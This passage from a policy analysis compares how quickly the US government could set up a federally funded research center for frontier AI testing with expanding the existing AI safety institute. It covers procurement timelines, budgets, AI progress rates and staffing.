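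The 18-month estimate is more precise than the evidence behind it. The Federation puts Homeland Security's systems engineering institute at 12 to 18 months "from notice of intent to full operation", but it gives no date for full operation, and the department announced the operator after 11 months. For NIST's center, the Federation counts to the announcement of the contract, before MITRE had started work. The 18 months is therefore best read as the time to a contract. Even so, it may be too low as an average because it leaves out plans that stalled.

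Commerce could realistically sign a contract within two years of deciding to create the laboratory, but getting a first evaluation in that time would be much harder. At the pace of NIST's cybersecurity center, the laboratory's first product would arrive about 28 months after the first notice, and Commerce would have to write its case for the laboratory before issuing that notice.

The Federation expects the prototype to show its value "on an accelerated timeline" but doesn't say how much faster. NIST's cybersecurity center is a fair test because it was about the same size. MITRE planned a staff of 40, and the procurement still took 515 days. A small center needs the same notice as a large one and usually the same kind of competition, so its operator would save time mainly after the award, when it had to find dozens of people instead of hundreds.

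Even the prototype would cost more than the AI institute's $10 million a year. Representative Jay Obernolte's bill to put the institute into law would provide $20 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Obernolte thinks the institute will need closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody could yet specify its exact needs.

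### Timetables for a larger institute

In-government institutes also take time to grow. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes to enlarge the existing institute in four phases:

- In the first 6 months, the government would find initial money, borrow classified computing from the Energy Department, and begin procurement of a highly secure computing facility.
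- From month 6 to month 12, it would put special hiring powers into use and give the director a direct channel to the National Security Council.
- From month 12 to month 18, it would start building the facility and recruit 80 to 150 technical staff.
- After month 18, the institute would reach full capacity.

So the enlarged institute would not reach full capacity before a new FFRDC could get a contract. An institute seems to be quicker to set up mostly when it starts small. But the existing team could keep testing models during the expansion, while a new FFRDC would have no team until the contract was awarded.

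The Federation put the setup cost at $155 million to $275 million and aimed for full capacity by early 2027. With the budget still at $10 million, the institute will almost certainly miss that date.

A 2024 bill in Congress, the Future of AI Innovation Act, set a much shorter deadline. It would have required an AI safety institute within 90 days of enactment, according to a comparison of two bills by the Future of Life Institute (2024), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI. The other bill, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, set no date. Neither became law. The 90-day deadline would have been easy to meet because the institute already existed, so the deadline is weak evidence of how fast an agency could build one from nothing.

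### If NIST had started an FFRDC in November 2023

If NIST had published a first notice for an AI FFRDC on November 1, 2023, the day Commerce announced its AI institute, and had kept to the cybersecurity center's pace, it would have awarded the contract around March 30, 2025. It would have announced the award on April 4, 520 days after the notice.

| Date | FFRDC at the cybersecurity center's pace | US institute |
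|---|---|---|
| January 31, 2024 | Comments close | More than 600 letters of interest in its consortium |
| July 6, 2024 | Partial draft of the request for proposals | First appropriation, seven named leaders |
| October 11, 2024 | Final request for proposals | Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, first test finished or nearly so |
| December 7, 2024 | Bids due | Two tests finished, one published |
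| March 30, 2025 | Contract awarded | Two tests published, first director gone |
| Late February 2026 | First product | Further tests published, including one of DeepSeek's models |

By May 2024 the institute had also set up a presence in the San Francisco area, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*. That October a national security memorandum made the institute the center of the whole government's testing of advanced models, according to the department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024). An FFRDC on this schedule would still have been waiting for bids in October.

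NIST would have had an operator by mid-June 2024 if it had matched the Homeland Security Institute's pace, but not until mid-May 2025 if it had matched the Medicare agency's. The earlier date is more than four months before the AI institute finished its first test.

The slower schedules would also have put the final decision during a change of administration. NIST would have received the bids six weeks before President Trump took office and evaluated them in the first weeks of his administration, which was cutting staff. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported on February 19 that all of NIST's probationary employees expected to be dismissed. Fortune (2025) reported that neither NIST nor its AI institute had a permanent leader that month. A new commerce secretary could easily have dropped an unsigned contract that his predecessor had planned.

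The public would have lost relatively little if the American tests of 2024 had not happened. The UK institute tested the same two models, and its published results would still have been available without an American partner. The main loss would have been the American biology results, because the UK institute chose not to publish its own. Neither test found a large jump in dangerous abilities. NIST called the findings on Claude preliminary, and the testers had limited time and resources.

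The institute gained more from running the tests. By March 2025 its staff had signed access agreements, built ways to run models as agents, and worked with specialists from other agencies. They had also adapted their software to work around faults in the version of o1 they received. An FFRDC's new operator would have had to learn much of this after the award.

### How far AI moves in 17 months

One common measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model can complete half the time. METR, a testing group, estimated in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. The UK institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) put the doubling time at 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time.

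If the length of tasks that the best AI model can do doubles every four months, it would double a little over four times during a 17-month procurement. If the best model could do one-hour tasks at the first notice, the best model at the award could do tasks of about 19 hours. The figure would be about 6 hours at METR's slower rate and about 55 hours at its faster rate.

The true uncertainty is greater than this wide range suggests. The tasks are mostly in software and related technical work, METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and past rates may not continue. A longer time horizon also isn't a direct measure of danger, since a model with a 19-hour time horizon on programming tasks may be no better at designing a pathogen than a model with a shorter one.

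The UK institute found that open models were four to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks. If that gap held, a cyber ability that first appeared in a closed model on the day of the notice would reach models anyone can download about 10 to 13 months before the FFRDC had an operator.

Delay would do the most harm when a new model has abilities that nobody has tested. It would do less harm if other government testers, such as the UK institute, examined the same models and published their findings. The center's plans would also go out of date during the wait. The time horizon would have doubled about seven times between the notice and a first product on day 850, so the sponsor would have to describe the work broadly enough to cover models very different from those it knew.

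### Whether an operator could catch up

MITRE could begin work 10 days after it won NIST's contract. Supporters of an FFRDC can cite this as some evidence that an established operator has researchers ready on the first day, but MITRE and ANSER were both still assembling their staff after their awards.

Even an FFRDC that delivered a finished test on the day of its award, day 515, would be 159 days behind the US institute. Hiring early can shorten only the period after the contract is awarded, and most of the delay comes before that.

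The pay argument is stronger in principle. The Federation estimates that new PhDs who join AI companies often receive twice the pay cap for most government workers, and senior researchers at least five times the cap.

An exemption from federal pay rules helps only if the sponsor provides enough money for higher salaries. HigherGov estimates that in its 2025 AI orders, NIST paid MITRE about as much per worker as the top salary on the main federal pay scale in 2024. That sum presumably covers benefits and overhead as well as salary, so MITRE was probably not using it to match AI companies' offers.

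The UK institute has a larger budget than its American counterpart and operates under government employment rules. It has more than three times the staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. More money might therefore help the US institute grow without a change in its legal form. No agency has set up an FFRDC to test frontier AI, so there is no direct evidence on whether one would grow faster with the same money.

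Suppose the institute produces useful tests at a steady rate from day 356, and an FFRDC starts on day 850 and works twice as fast. The FFRDC would catch up with the institute's total on day 1,344, almost four years after the first notice. If it worked only 20 percent faster, it would catch up about nine years after the notice.

A center with twice the budget could plausibly work twice as fast, but an institute with the same extra money would also speed up. The model also treats early and late tests as equally valuable. The early gap matters less if the most dangerous AI models arrive after 2028 than if they arrive sooner.

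### Whether a contract lasts longer

The best argument for accepting a slower start is that an FFRDC might last longer. NIST and the Medicare agency have kept their FFRDCs and the organizations that run them, while the AI institute has lost directors and stopped publishing its assessments. According to Transformer, the White House removed Collin Burns, the former Anthropic researcher hired to lead the institute in April 2026. The next month, Commerce took down web pages about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and gave no explanation.

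An FFRDC's operator could probably have kept Burns, but it might not have been able to continue publishing. The terms that the FAR requires in a sponsoring agreement don't include a right for the operator to publish, so the parties would have to negotiate one, ideally before the award.

FFRDCs and AI institutes inside government have survived about equally well so far. All five completed FFRDCs were still open three years after they got an operator, and both institutes were still testing models three years after their launch or announcement. FFRDCs have a longer record only because they are older. Some FFRDCs later closed or lost their status, and a five-year contract doesn't oblige the sponsor to place orders for all five years.

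A lack of funding may be a bigger threat to a new AI FFRDC than closure. If it depended on the same annual appropriation as the AI institute, it could have a long contract but receive few orders for work.

### Running an institute while preparing an FFRDC

The government can have both an FFRDC and an in-house institute. NIST kept its in-house cybersecurity center running while it created an FFRDC to support the center. Under the Federation's proposal for a National AI Laboratory, the existing AI institute would likewise stay in place and supervise the laboratory, and the two would regularly exchange information and perhaps staff.

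The main drawback is the staff time the procurement would take. If the institute had 40 people and four of them spent half their time on it, the institute would lose about 5 percent of its working time. The real loss would be larger, because the procurement would need the most experienced people and the institute has no permanent director. That still seems minor compared with postponing all testing for 17 months.

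The government could also use existing FFRDCs. In its 2026 proposal, the Federation of American Scientists suggests that the Defense Department designate some of them, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors of frontier AI evaluations. It acknowledges that adding an assessor would take time and money, but these centers already have secure buildings and technical staff. They could do part of the work, especially on cybersecurity, while Commerce set up a center with a broader mission.

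If Commerce published a first notice on January 1, 2027, and matched NIST's earlier pace, it would award the contract at the end of May 2028. The first product would follow around the end of April 2029, three months after the next president took office. An eight-month delay would leave the award to the new administration, which could cancel it. The government would then lose the effort it had put into planning the FFRDC, but it would still have a working team if the AI institute had kept testing in the meantime.
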